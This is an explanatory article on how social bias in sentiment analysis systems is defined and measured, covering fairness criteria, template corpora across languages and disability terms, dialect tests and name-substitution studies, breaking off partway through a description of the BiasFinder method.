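# Social bias in sentiment analysis systems: how it is measured, how it is reduced, and which notion of fairness the tests assume

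## What does a sentiment analysis system do, and what would make it biased?

A sentiment analysis system takes a text, such as a hotel review, a tweet or a survey answer, and rates how positive, negative or emotional it is. The result is a class, a grade or a number. Companies use these systems to sort customer feedback, financial analysts use them to follow the mood on stock forums, and social scientists use them to track emotions across too many posts to read by hand. Researchers call a system socially biased when its scores, or the errors in them, depend on the gender, race, religion, age or disability of the people a text mentions or of its author.

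Uses of sentiment analysis differ in how much they depend on a single score. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in social research, which is to compare the share of posts expressing an emotion between two groups or two periods. If 30% of one group's posts are classified as negative and 20% of the other's, the researcher reports a relative difference of 50%. A customer-support system that ranks complaints by anger acts on each score separately. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists better public health and commerce among the technology's possible benefits, and suppressing dissidents and manipulating voters among its dangers.

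### Scores, classes and gold labels

The simplest output is one of two classes, positive or negative. Many systems add a neutral class, and finer scales have five, seven or nine grades. Other systems return a number. *SemEval-2018 Task 1* (Mohammad, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that covered several of these formats on tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish. Entrants predicted valence, which is how positive a text is, from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), or sorted the tweets into seven ordered classes. Separate tasks covered the intensity of anger, fear, joy and sadness, also from 0 to 1. Emotion intensity is different from valence. For example, a furious tweet should score near 1 for anger and near 0 for valence.

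Researchers turn a sentiment score into a class by choosing cut-off points, and different researchers choose different ones. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) uses product feedback and classes scores between 0.35 and 0.65 as neutral on a three-class scale. On its five-class scale, the positive band begins at 0.6, so a comment that scores 0.62 is neutral on the first scale but positive on the second.

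To judge whether an output is right, researchers compare it with a gold label, the human judgment they treat as correct. Mohammad and colleagues used a comparative method for their intensity scores, in which annotators typically see four texts at a time and pick the highest and the lowest on the quality being measured. Each answer determines the order of five of the six pairs among the four texts, and researchers calculate a text's score from how often annotators picked it as highest or lowest. Smirnov and colleagues took their gold labels from TalkLife, a social media platform for sharing emotional experiences, where people tag their own posts with a mood. Accuracy therefore means matching how a text reads to a stranger when annotators supply the labels, and matching what the writer reported feeling when writers do.

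### Word lists, trained classifiers and language models

A word list, or lexicon, gives each word a fixed value. The widely used tool VADER looks up the words it recognises, applies some rules for context and combines the values into one score from −1 to 1. Smirnov and colleagues treat a VADER score of 0.05 or more as positive. *The Promise of Large Language Models in Digital Health* (2025), which concerns posts in online health communities, treats scores between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral, so a post scoring 0.07 would be positive in the first study and neutral in the second. According to *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026), word lists are attractive because anyone can inspect what each word contributed to the score, but they handle context poorly. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) illustrates this weakness with short stories that convey emotion without naming it. VADER reacted to words from the plots,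 such as "died" in a story about a medical failure or "withdrawal" in one about money.

A trained classifier learns from texts with gold labels. The training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions come close to those labels, and the model then scores texts it has not seen. Developers now usually start from a transformer such as RoBERTa, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and continue training it on labelled tweets or reviews. A trained classifier can also use word lists. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, report that many of the 219 submissions they examined combined neural representations of the text with values from sentiment word lists.

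With a large language model, the developer can write an instruction instead of supplying labelled examples. Smirnov and colleagues put an instruction before each post, telling the model to classify its sentiment as negative, neutral or positive and to return the label in a fixed format. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) summarises work in marketing research showing that models as early as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could match and in some cases beat trained classifiers this way. Trained classifiers remain useful where labels are plentiful. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, cites software-engineering texts on which small trained models again outperformed large language models once developers had enough labelled data. All three kinds of system remain in use, and Smirnov and colleagues ran three word lists, five trained classifiers and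 nine language models on posts from the same platform.

### Whom a text mentions and who wrote it

A sentiment analysis system has mention bias if its score depends on which group the text mentions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the pair "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry". The speaker is equally angry in both, but a system with mention bias scores them differently. Two texts that are the same except for the group they mention are called a counterfactual pair. The words that signal the group, such as "man", "woman" or the name "Latoya", are called identity terms. The example pair comes from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a set of 8,640 short test sentences.

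Author bias means that scores or error rates depend on the group the writer belongs to. For example, a writer might tag the post "Nobody has called all week" as lonely. The post names no group, so there is no identity term to swap. If a system labels such posts neutral more often for one group of writers than for another, evaluators can detect the difference only if they know which group each writer belongs to. Some texts raise both problems at once, as when a reviewer who begins "As a deaf customer" mentions a group and belongs to it.

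Researchers have often failed to distinguish bias involving the people a text mentions from bias involving its author. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, surveyed 146 papers on bias in language processing, 15 of them on sentiment analysis, and found the term "racial bias" used for both bias expressed in text and bias against authors. Kiritchenko and Mohammad motivate their work partly with a customer-support system that prioritizes an angry man's call over an equally angry woman's. That example concerns the speaker, but their test sentences vary the person mentioned, and they state that they do not compare accuracy on texts by different groups of writers. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) explicitly separates gender bias into categories for the person spoken about, the speaker and the person addressed.

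Blodgett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system shows some groups in a less favourable light, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Allocational harm is the unfair distribution of things like credit or jobs. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (Dev, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) describes two narrower categories that fit sentiment analysis closely. Disparagement is model behaviour that reinforces the idea that certain groups are less valuable and deserve less respect. For example, a news monitor that rates neutral sentences about one religion as negative would demean its members, even if nobody lost money or a job over it. A quality-of-service harm arises when a model fails to perform equitably for different groups. A mental-health service that misses distress in some patients' messages would serve those patients worse without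 portraying them in any way.

Mention bias might lead not only to demeaning portrayal but also to poor service, the harm more readily associated with author bias. If a system misreads hotel reviews that contain "my wife", for example, people who write about their wives have their opinions read less accurately. Dev and colleagues tag the gender half of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test with quality of service as well as stereotyping, dehumanization and erasure, although only the person mentioned varies in it. They do not tag the race half with quality of service.

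### Three definitions of fairness

To test for bias, researchers need a condition that a system either meets or fails. In the formulas below, Y is the gold label and Ŷ is the system's prediction, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A is the group the text mentions in a study of mention bias, or the writer's group in a study of author bias. The vertical bar means "given that".

Demographic parity, in the form that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, state for two groups, is the condition

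P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

In words: both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, whatever the gold labels.

Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in the same paper, brings the gold label in:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalised odds means that the system recognises the same share of truly positive texts in each group (the true positive rate) and wrongly calls the same share of truly negative texts positive (the false positive rate). For a system that returns a number, equalised odds holds at every cut-off point if the score is statistically independent of the group among texts with the same gold label.

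Counterfactual fairness comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, and concerns individuals, where the other two definitions concern group averages. For a person in group a with other observed features x, the condition is

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. U stands for unobserved background facts about the person, and A←a′ means that the group is set to a′ while those facts stay fixed. In words: the prediction would be the same if this person had belonged to another group. The condition needs a causal model, because changing the group may change other things too. Kusner and colleagues imagine a race whose members are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. An insurer that sets its prices by car colour alone fails the test, since a driver of another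 race might have bought a car of another colour. By the same reasoning, a writer from another group might have chosen different words.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed a narrower version for text that leaves the writer alone and edits only the words:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x)

Here f(x) is the score of the text x, Φ(x) is the set of its edited versions and ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate. For "Some people are gay", one edited version is "Some people are straight". This test suits mention bias because the text contains an identity term that can be swapped.

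### The definitions at work on 200 texts

Suppose a system has classified 100 reviews that mention women and 100 that mention men, with these invented results:

| Texts | Gold label | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention women | Positive | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Mention women | Negative | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Mention men | Positive | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Mention men | Negative | 12 | 48 | 60 |

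Demographic parity compares the rates of positive predictions and ignores the gold labels. The system predicted positive sentiment for 48 + 8 = 56 of the 100 reviews that mention women and 32 + 12 = 44 of the 100 that mention men. The rates differ by 12 percentage points, so the system fails demographic parity.

Equalised odds compares the two groups separately for each gold label. The true positive rate is 48/60 = 80% for women and 32/40 = 80% for men. The false positive rate is 8/40 = 20% for women and 12/60 = 20% for men. Both rates are equal across the groups, so the system satisfies equalised odds.

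The two criteria can also conflict in the opposite direction. A second system might give the same results on the reviews that mention women, but call 36 of the 40 positive reviews about men positive, along with 20 of the 60 negative ones. Both groups now receive 56 positive predictions, so demographic parity holds. But the true positive rate is 80% for women and 90% for men, and the false positive rate is 20% for women and 33% for men.

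Both calculations use only the prediction, the gold label and the group, all of which are in the table. The table cannot show whether a system is counterfactually fair, because the reviews that mention women and the reviews that mention men are different reviews. Suppose the 200 texts include "My sister sent the soup back" but not "My brother sent the soup back". One system might give both sentences the same label, while another gives them opposite labels. If the two systems agree on all 200 reviews, they produce the same table. Garg and colleagues point out more generally that a classifier can satisfy equalised odds while completely failing counterfactual fairness, and vice versa.

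A tester can tell the two systems apart only by writing the missing sentence and running both systems on it. Say the sister sentence scores 0.31 for valence and the brother sentence 0.37. The difference is 0.06, which passes if ε is 0.10 and fails if ε is 0.05. The counterfactual gap is the average absolute difference over many such pairs. It is calculated from the scores themselves, so it includes shifts too small to change a text's class. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, sorted 22 published bias measures and found that all six counterfactual measures use the model's probabilities, while 13 of the 16 group measures use its final predictions.

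The comparison needs no gold label, but it assumes that both sentences deserve the same score. That assumption is safe for the soup example but fails for "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only the first is commonly used as an insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and their definition lets the tester leave them out of Φ(x).

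## What do tests with fill-in-the-blank sentences show?

A template test consists of short sentences with a slot for an identity term. The tester writes "___ feels angry" once, then fills the slot with "my sister", "my brother" and other terms to produce many counterfactual pairs with little work. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's Equity Evaluation Corpus works this way, and later researchers have adapted the method to other languages, to disability and to the English of non-native speakers. Most of the systems tested on the original corpus in 2018 consistently favoured one group, though usually by less than 3% of the scale.

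### How 11 templates become 8,640 sentences

Kiritchenko and Mohammad wrote eleven templates. Seven combine a person with an emotion word, as in "My daughter feels devastated" or "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". The other four contain no emotion word, as in "I saw my uncle in the market".

The person slot has 60 fillers. Twenty are words and phrases in matched pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "my aunt" and "my uncle". The other 40 are first names, ten for each combination of gender and race, including African American names such as Latoya and Jamel and European American names such as Katie and Frank. Each emotional template also takes 20 emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, which vary in strength (for example, from "annoyed" to "enraged"). The seven emotional templates therefore produce 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences each and the four neutral ones produce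 60 each, for a total of 8,640.

None of these sentences has a gold label for intensity, so a useless system that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 would pass perfectly. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of fairness datasets, describes the corpus as a stress test rather than a representative picture of the population. The corpus covers only two genders and two racial groups, and its sentences do not reflect how people usually write about them.

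The systems came from the SemEval-2018 competition on tweets, in which 50 teams made 219 submissions to the English tasks that used scores from 0 to 1. The organisers gave the teams the corpus as an extra test set, without saying where it came from, and told them to run the same final system on both test sets. The teams didn't learn the purpose of the sentences until after the competition, so they could not tune their systems for the bias test.

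### How the test reaches a verdict

For gender, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made eleven comparisons for each combination of template and emotion word. Ten compared a female phrase with its male counterpart, and the eleventh compared the average scores for the 20 female names and the 20 male names. There are 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 combinations, counting each neutral template once, which gives 11 × 144 = 1,584 gender comparisons per system. For race, they made one comparison per combination, 144 in all, between the average scores for the 20 African American names and the 20 European American names.

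They then ran a paired t-test on each system's differences. If d̄ is the mean difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of comparisons, the test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s / √n)

A large t means the mean difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With 219 submissions and two tests each, that rule would produce about 22 false positives even if no system were biased. Kiritchenko and Mohammad therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and required a p-value below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

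This strict threshold makes chance findings unlikely, but very small differences can still pass it. Suppose a system's differences have a standard deviation of 0.03. Over 1,584 comparisons, a mean difference of about 0.003 would be significant. The t-test also treats the comparisons as independent, but they overlap. "My mom" and "my dad" appear in 144 of them, so if a system has learned a slightly higher value for "mom", the test counts that one quirk 144 times.

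### Results for the 219 submissions

The table gives the number of submissions whose scores were significantly higher for one group, and the number with no significant difference.

| Quantity predicted | Submissions | Gender: no difference | Women higher | Men higher | Race: no difference | African American names higher | European American names higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
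| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Of the 36 systems that predicted valence, 31 showed a significant difference by gender and 33 showed one by race. Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness when a sentence contained an African American name, and more joy when it contained a European American one. Sentences with European American names also received higher valence scores from 29 of the 36 valence systems.

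The gender results are less uniform. More systems gave the higher score to sentences about women for anger, joy and valence, and to sentences about men for fear. For sadness, the split was nearly even. Kiritchenko and Mohammad connect this pattern with stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The first stereotype fits the results only loosely, because a system that treated women as more emotional in general should also have predicted more sadness and fear for them.

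The differences were small, averaging at most 0.03 in either direction among systems with a significant result. For the 29 valence systems that favoured European American names, the average difference was 0.011 in the comparisons where those names scored higher. Kiritchenko and Mohammad report a largest difference of 0.34 for a single pair, although one very inaccurate system, described in an appendix, had differences from −1 to 1. Race differences look smaller than gender differences partly because each race score averages 20 names, which hides a large effect from any one name.

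A system could also pass the t-test even if its scores depend strongly on gender, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. On anger, the scores of the 12 submissions with no significant difference shifted by an average of 0.042 where the female sentence scored higher and 0.043 where the male sentence did. Both figures are nearly twice the average for all 46 submissions, though the very inaccurate system probably inflates them. The counterfactual gap would count every shift because it ignores direction.

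Most submissions that showed no significant difference did badly on the real tweets. Of the five most accurate systems for each emotion, three showed no significant gender difference on anger, one on joy and one on sadness. Systems of middling accuracy were often the most sensitive to the identity term, while many of the top ten or fifteen had a narrower spread of differences.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also looked at the four neutral templates alone. Only 5 of the 36 valence systems showed a significant gender difference, all favouring women. These templates supply just 44 comparisons, so with the standard deviation of 0.03 used above, the mean difference would have to reach about 0.02 to be significant. The drop in significant results is therefore not evidence that neutral sentences produce less bias. Average differences tended, if anything, to be larger than on the full set, perhaps because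 no emotion word dominated the score.

### Repeating the test on language models

The 2018 results come from an earlier generation of systems. Many of the submissions used support vector machines, a classic method for learning from labelled examples, or LSTMs, a type of neural network that transformers have since largely replaced.

In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) ran the same 8,640 sentences through four small language models: TinyLlama, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They told each model to rate the intensity of the emotion in each sentence from 1 to 100, then compared the average scores for each group.

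Phi, Mistral and Llama gave sentences about women slightly higher average scores for all four emotions. Phi's gaps were all below 0.6 points, while Llama's ranged from 0.9 points for joy to 3.3 for fear. In Kumar and colleagues' figures, TinyLlama scored sentences about men higher for anger, fear and sadness, although they write that every model scored women higher. For race, the direction most common in 2018 no longer dominated. Phi gave marginally higher scores to sentences with African American names for every emotion, and Mistral gave higher scores to those with European American names. Llama rated sentences with African American names as angrier and very slightly more fearful, but less joyful and less sad.

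It is hard to know how many of these gaps are real, because Kumar and colleagues ran no significance tests and used a sampling setting that lets a model score the same sentence differently each time. A single word could also change an average substantially. TinyLlama's anger scores were 4.3 points lower for African American names, and 3.6 of those points came from "displeasing", which it rated 44 with African American names and 80 with European American ones. That looks more like erratic output than consistent racial bias. All four models were also small by the standards of 2023 and 2024, when they were released, so the results are weak evidence about the large models that companies now use.

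The closest evidence for larger models comes from a test with a similar design but different questions. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, responded to 211 short biographical texts into which 200 first names had been inserted. The models answered yes-or-no questions on 39 traits, such as whether the person was aggressive, warm or hireable. Törnberg compared how often each model answered yes when a text contained a White name with how often it did so when the same text contained a Black, Arab, Asian or Hispanic name.

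The gaps were again small and mostly in the same direction. Eighteen of the 19 models classified people with Black names as aggressive more often, by an average of 1.2 percentage points, and 18 classified them as warm less often, by 2.3 points. After correction for the number of tests, only one model's aggression gap was significant on its own. Agreement among 18 models is still hard to attribute to chance, but it is weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because the models were all tested on the same texts and names and were probably trained on overlapping data.

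Hireability showed the opposite pattern, with all 19 models favouring Black names, by 3.1 points on average, and Arab names, by 7.6. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained the models to avoid discrimination in hiring, the form of bias that auditors check most, and have overcorrected there while leaving other stereotypes in place. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have concluded that the models favour minorities. The 2018 results could also mislead someone who looked at only one emotion, because the group with the higher score changed with the emotion.

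### What changes in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German

English is an unusually easy language for template tests, because a tester can usually swap "he" for "she" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, worked with native speakers to adapt the corpus to Japanese, simplified Chinese, Spanish and German, and had to change the templates for several reasons:

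- Spanish adjectives agree with the person's gender, so "he is angry" is *él está enfadado* but "she is angry" is *ella está enfadada*, and the emotion word changes along with the pronoun. Some Spanish emotions also need the verb "to have" where others need "to be".
- German required gender agreement and different noun endings for different grammatical roles.
- Japanese required separate active and passive forms of the emotion words.
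- Chinese has no such agreement, but a literal translation of "found himself in a threatening situation" sounds odd, so the Chinese template means simply that the person was in one.

Sentences about race and migration needed more than grammatical changes. In German and Japanese, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues usually named the minority but not the majority, pairing a sentence about "the Turk", for example, with one about "him". People rarely specify that someone belongs to the majority, and a sentence that does can sound strange. In Spanish, the researchers used first names associated with migrants and non-migrants, but acknowledged that those names also suggest social class. In Chinese, they tested only gender because they lacked a suitable source of terms for race and migration.

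Their systems learned from Amazon reviews and graded each text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The bias measure is the average difference within pairs:

bias = (1/N) Σ [R(sᵢ | A = a) − R(sᵢ | A = b)]

R is the grade, sᵢ is a test sentence and N is the number of pairs. a stands for men or the majority group, and b for women or the minority. The result can range from −4 to 4. A positive value means that sentences about women or the minority received lower grades, and a negative value means the opposite. If 12 pairs in 100 differ by one grade against women and the rest are equal, the bias is 0.12. It is also 0.12 if the man's sentence gets a 5 and the woman's a 1 in three pairs in 100, and the rest are equal.

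Those two cases would feel very different to the people affected, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also recorded which grades changed to which. Their simplest German system, a support vector machine, often changed its grade from very positive to very negative when the sentence mentioned a minority. The Japanese equivalent often changed its grade from neutral to very negative. Systems built on pre-trained transformers made many smaller changes and were less biased overall.

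Gender bias appeared in every language, and it was often against men. Similarly, in the 2018 valence results, 22 of the 36 systems scored sentences about women higher and 9 scored sentences about men higher. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues explain that stereotypes of men include violence and aggression as well as competence. A system that matches biographies to jobs may favour men because it associates them with prestige, while a sentiment system may score sentences about men lower because it associates them with aggression. A tester who looks only for lower scores for women could therefore miss bias against men.

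Systems in the other languages also tended to be more biased than the English ones, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues kept the type of model, the amount of training data and the subject matter the same. The comparison is more reliable for gender than for race, because the English race test swaps one name for another, while the German one swaps a pronoun for an explicit group label. Such a label may well change the sentiment score more than a name does in any language.

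*Mapping the Multilingual Margins* (2022) extended the corpus to Spanish and Arabic, added new English sentences, and examined combinations of characteristics. Combinations matter because a system might treat women and men alike on average, and two ethnic groups alike on average, yet still give lower scores to the women of one group. The study found significant biases, for both single characteristics and combinations, across five models that predict emotion intensity.

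A bad result on any of these corpora is stronger evidence of bias than a good result is of its absence. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues stress that such a test can reveal the biases it covers but cannot rule out others. They advise testing several paraphrases of each template because rewording can change the outcome.

### Disability terms

In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) applied the method to ready-made sentiment tools. They note that Hutchinson and colleagues (2020) had already examined disability bias in language models and word embeddings, the numerical representations of words inside such models. The *Automated Ableism* corpus has 1,920 sentences and uses ten templates, such as "I am a ___ student" and "My ___ neighbour has a butterfly garden".

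The slot takes four kinds of filler: clinical terms such as "hearing loss" and "depression", everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind", terms for people without disabilities such as "neurotypical", and ordinary adjectives such as "good" and "new". Venkit and colleagues compared each sentence with a version that left the slot empty. The table shows the average change on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday disability terms | Terms for non-disabled people | Ordinary adjectives |
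|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Google Cloud | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

VADER and TextBlob are free tools based on word lists, and DistilBERT is a small transformer that anyone can download. Their scores drop by far more than the average differences in the 2018 gender and race tests, even after adjusting for their scale being twice as wide.

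Results for single terms suggest that the drops come from particular entries in the word lists. In VADER, "attention deficit disorder" lowered the score by 0.57, "depression" by 0.47, "blind" by 0.32 and "hearing loss" by 0.24. The other six disability terms changed it by about 0.01 at most. This would fit a list that gives negative values to words like "deficit", "depression" and "loss" and has no entry for "deaf" or "autistic". TextBlob's score did not change for any of the clinical terms but fell by 0.45 for "blind" and 0.34 for "deaf".

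Venkit and colleagues conclude that all four tools are significantly biased against disabled people. The evidence is weakest for Google's service, the only commercial one. Clinical terms for disability lowered its scores by only 0.04, which was statistically significant, but inserting an ordinary adjective lowered them by 0.05. A customer relying on this test would have much more reason to avoid VADER or TextBlob than Google.

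The choice of terms also affects how strongly a drop in sentiment score indicates bias. Someone who mentions a friend's depression may well be reporting something sad, and a human reader might rate the sentence lower too, which would make the pair an asymmetric counterfactual. "I am a deaf student" is a better test because it states a fact about the speaker and nothing in it is sad.

### Word choice and dialect as signs of the writer

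The tests described so far all vary the person mentioned. The same method can test for author bias if the tester varies words that one group of writers tends to use. Zhiltsova, Caton and Mulwa (2019), in *Mitigation of Unintended Biases against Non-Native English Texts in Sentiment Analysis*, did this for non-native speakers of English, who tend to prefer cognates, English words that resemble words in their first language. For example, a French speaker is more likely to write "fatigue", and a German speaker "weariness".

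Zhiltsova and colleagues used a single template, "Talking about ___ made me feel ___". The first slot took either a cognate or its synonym, and the second took one of the corpus's 40 emotion words. They found 292 suitable noun pairs for French, 45 for Italian and 32 for Spanish, and scored the sentences with four word-list tools.

All four tools gave sentences with French cognates significantly different scores for at least three of the four emotions. SentimentR's scores differed for the most pairs, 133 of the 292, and TextBlob's for only about 20. For instance, "deficit" could receive a more extreme score than "shortage". Spanish cognates changed the results of two tools, Afinn and SentimentR. Italian cognates changed nothing, because none of the words in the Italian pairs appeared in any of the lists.

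The 23,360 French sentences provide less evidence than their number suggests. Afinn's p-value for French was 0.01114 for all four emotions, probably because a word list adds a fixed value for "deficit" whatever emotion word comes next. If so, repeating the pair with 40 emotion words adds almost no new evidence. The assumption that both sentences deserve the same score is also weaker here than for "my aunt" and "my uncle", because near-synonyms can differ in tone. None of the test sentences came from non-native speakers. The experiment shows that word lists treat some cognates differently from their synonyms, but how much this distorts a real French writer's scores depends on how often they use such words.

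Törnberg's study included a test of this kind on current language models. It used 20 short messages, each written with the same content in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. All 19 models judged the dialect version angry more often, by an average of 15 percentage points, and the gap was significant for nine of them. This gap is more than ten times the 1.2-point gap in aggression between Black and White names, although the two comparisons used different questions and texts. Törnberg systematically added dialect features from a published inventory, so the messages may contain more of them than people normally use at once, and the gap in everyday posts could be smaller.

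## What is found when the identity is changed in realistic text?

Real reviews and comments are longer than template sentences, mix praise with complaint, mention the same person several times and contain details that no tester would think to put in a template. A system could pass a test made of sentences like "I saw my uncle in the market" and still score real reviews differently when the identity of the people in them is changed. Researchers have therefore edited real texts, or had language models write more varied ones, while still comparing identities in the same way.

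The size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers change. Making everyone in a film review male or female usually moves its sentiment score by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping famous names has a much larger effect. When researchers put different celebrities' names into the same online comment, the highest and lowest scores differed by about a fifth of the scale on average.

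### The counterfactual gap with several substitutions

If a text has several edited versions, the tester needs a way to combine the differences. Garg and colleagues define the counterfactual gap of a text x as

gap(x) = (1/|Φ(x)|) Σ |f(x) − f(x′)|

As before, f(x) is the score and Φ(x) is the set of edited versions, of which there are |Φ(x)|. A dataset's gap is the average gap over all its texts that have at least one valid edit.

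Their own classifier predicts toxicity, the probability that a comment is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, but the calculation works the same way for sentiment. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. With "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" in place of "gay", the scores were 0.02, 0.28 and 0.46. The gap is therefore

(0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52) / 3 ≈ 0.73

If the original sentence is "Some people are straight", the same four scores give a gap of (0.96 + 0.26 + 0.44) / 3 ≈ 0.55. A dataset's gap therefore depends partly on which groups its texts are about.

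The average gap was 0.140 on real non-toxic comments and 0.180 on non-toxic template sentences, so for this classifier, at least, the templates did not understate the problem in ordinary text. Garg and colleagues used only real comments of at most ten words or word pieces, because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts. They analysed toxic comments separately, since they expected more asymmetric counterfactuals among them, and found a gap of 0.241.

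### Famous names

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, replaced pronouns in online comments with the names of well-known people. They measured the effect on the score in three ways:

- **Score sensitivity** belongs to a single name. It is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all comments, where x is the original comment and xₙ is the version with the name n. It keeps its sign, so it shows whether the name raises or lowers scores.
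- **Score deviation** is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over the comments.
- **Score range** is the difference between a comment's highest and lowest scores across the names, again averaged over the comments.

For example, their sentiment model, which scores from −1 to 1, gave "I hate Katy Perry" −0.10, "I hate Justin Timberlake" −0.30, "I hate Taylor Swift" −0.40 and "I hate Rihanna" −0.60. Across the four names, the scores have a range of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.18. If "I hate her" had scored −0.35, Rihanna's name would have lowered the score by 0.25 and Katy Perry's would have raised it by 0.25.

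The main test used 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook posts by politicians, Facebook posts by other public figures, Reddit, and a fitness forum. The average range was between 0.36 and 0.42, and the average deviation was between 0.07 and 0.083. The range is about five times the deviation, so most names must have produced scores much closer together than the two extremes. Adding names can never reduce the range, so it is a poor measure for comparing studies with lists of different lengths.

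Prabhakaran and colleagues also tested a toxicity model, in which names had the most influence on the scores of comments with few other signs of toxicity. This fits the 2018 template results, in which average differences tended to be larger in sentences without an emotion word.

These results do not directly measure bias against a protected group. Prabhakaran and colleagues chose controversial people, whose names were likely to carry strong associations, and some of those associations are part of a sentence's meaning. As they point out, "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different scores.

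Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, reduced this problem by using a narrower task, in which the system judges the attitude that a sentence expresses towards one person in it. The sentence "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" is favourable to X whoever X is. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news articles and tested seven language models in six languages, producing nearly 25 million predictions.

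Their inconsistency measure uses entropy, which shows how evenly a set of predictions is spread over the possible labels:

IC = (1/m) Σ H(Yᵢ), with H(Yᵢ) = −Σ p log p

Yᵢ is the set of labels that sentence i received with the different names, p is the share of names that received a given label, and m is the number of sentences. If every name gets the same label, the entropy is 0. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.47 if 90% of the names get "neutral" and 10% get "negative", and 1.58 if the names are split evenly over three labels.

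All seven models, which date from 2023 or 2024, were inconsistent in every language. They tended to give more positive labels to politicians of the left and centre, and more negative labels to those of the right and far right. This pattern was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese, and stronger in the larger versions of Qwen and Llama than in the smaller ones.

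To find out how much of this came from political reputation, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, birth year and country. The differences between political groups largely disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. Women's names still scored a little higher than men's (0.03 against −0.01), and Russian and other non-Western names tended to score lower. Gender and origin were therefore still associated with the scores, but much more weakly than a politician's reputation was.

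### Turning reviews into templates

Pronouns in a comment are easy to replace with a name, but changing a person's gender throughout a review takes more work. Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *BiasFinder*, automated the process. Their program handles gender in five steps:

1. It finds the people in the text, using software that recognises names, gendered pronouns and nouns such as "guy".
2. It links every expression that refers to the same person. In a review of *Never Been Kissed*, for example, it links "Drew Barrymore", "she" and "her". It discards texts that mention more than one person, because the linking software makes mistakes that could leave half a person unchanged.
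3. It replaces each linked expression with a slot for the right kind of word, so "Drew Barrymore is excellent again, she plays her part well" becomes "[name] is excellent again, [he/she] plays [his/her] part well".
4. It fills the slots consistently, using 30 common American male names and 30 female ones.
5. It runs all the versions through the sentiment system and flags every male–female pair in which one version is classed as positive and the other as negative.

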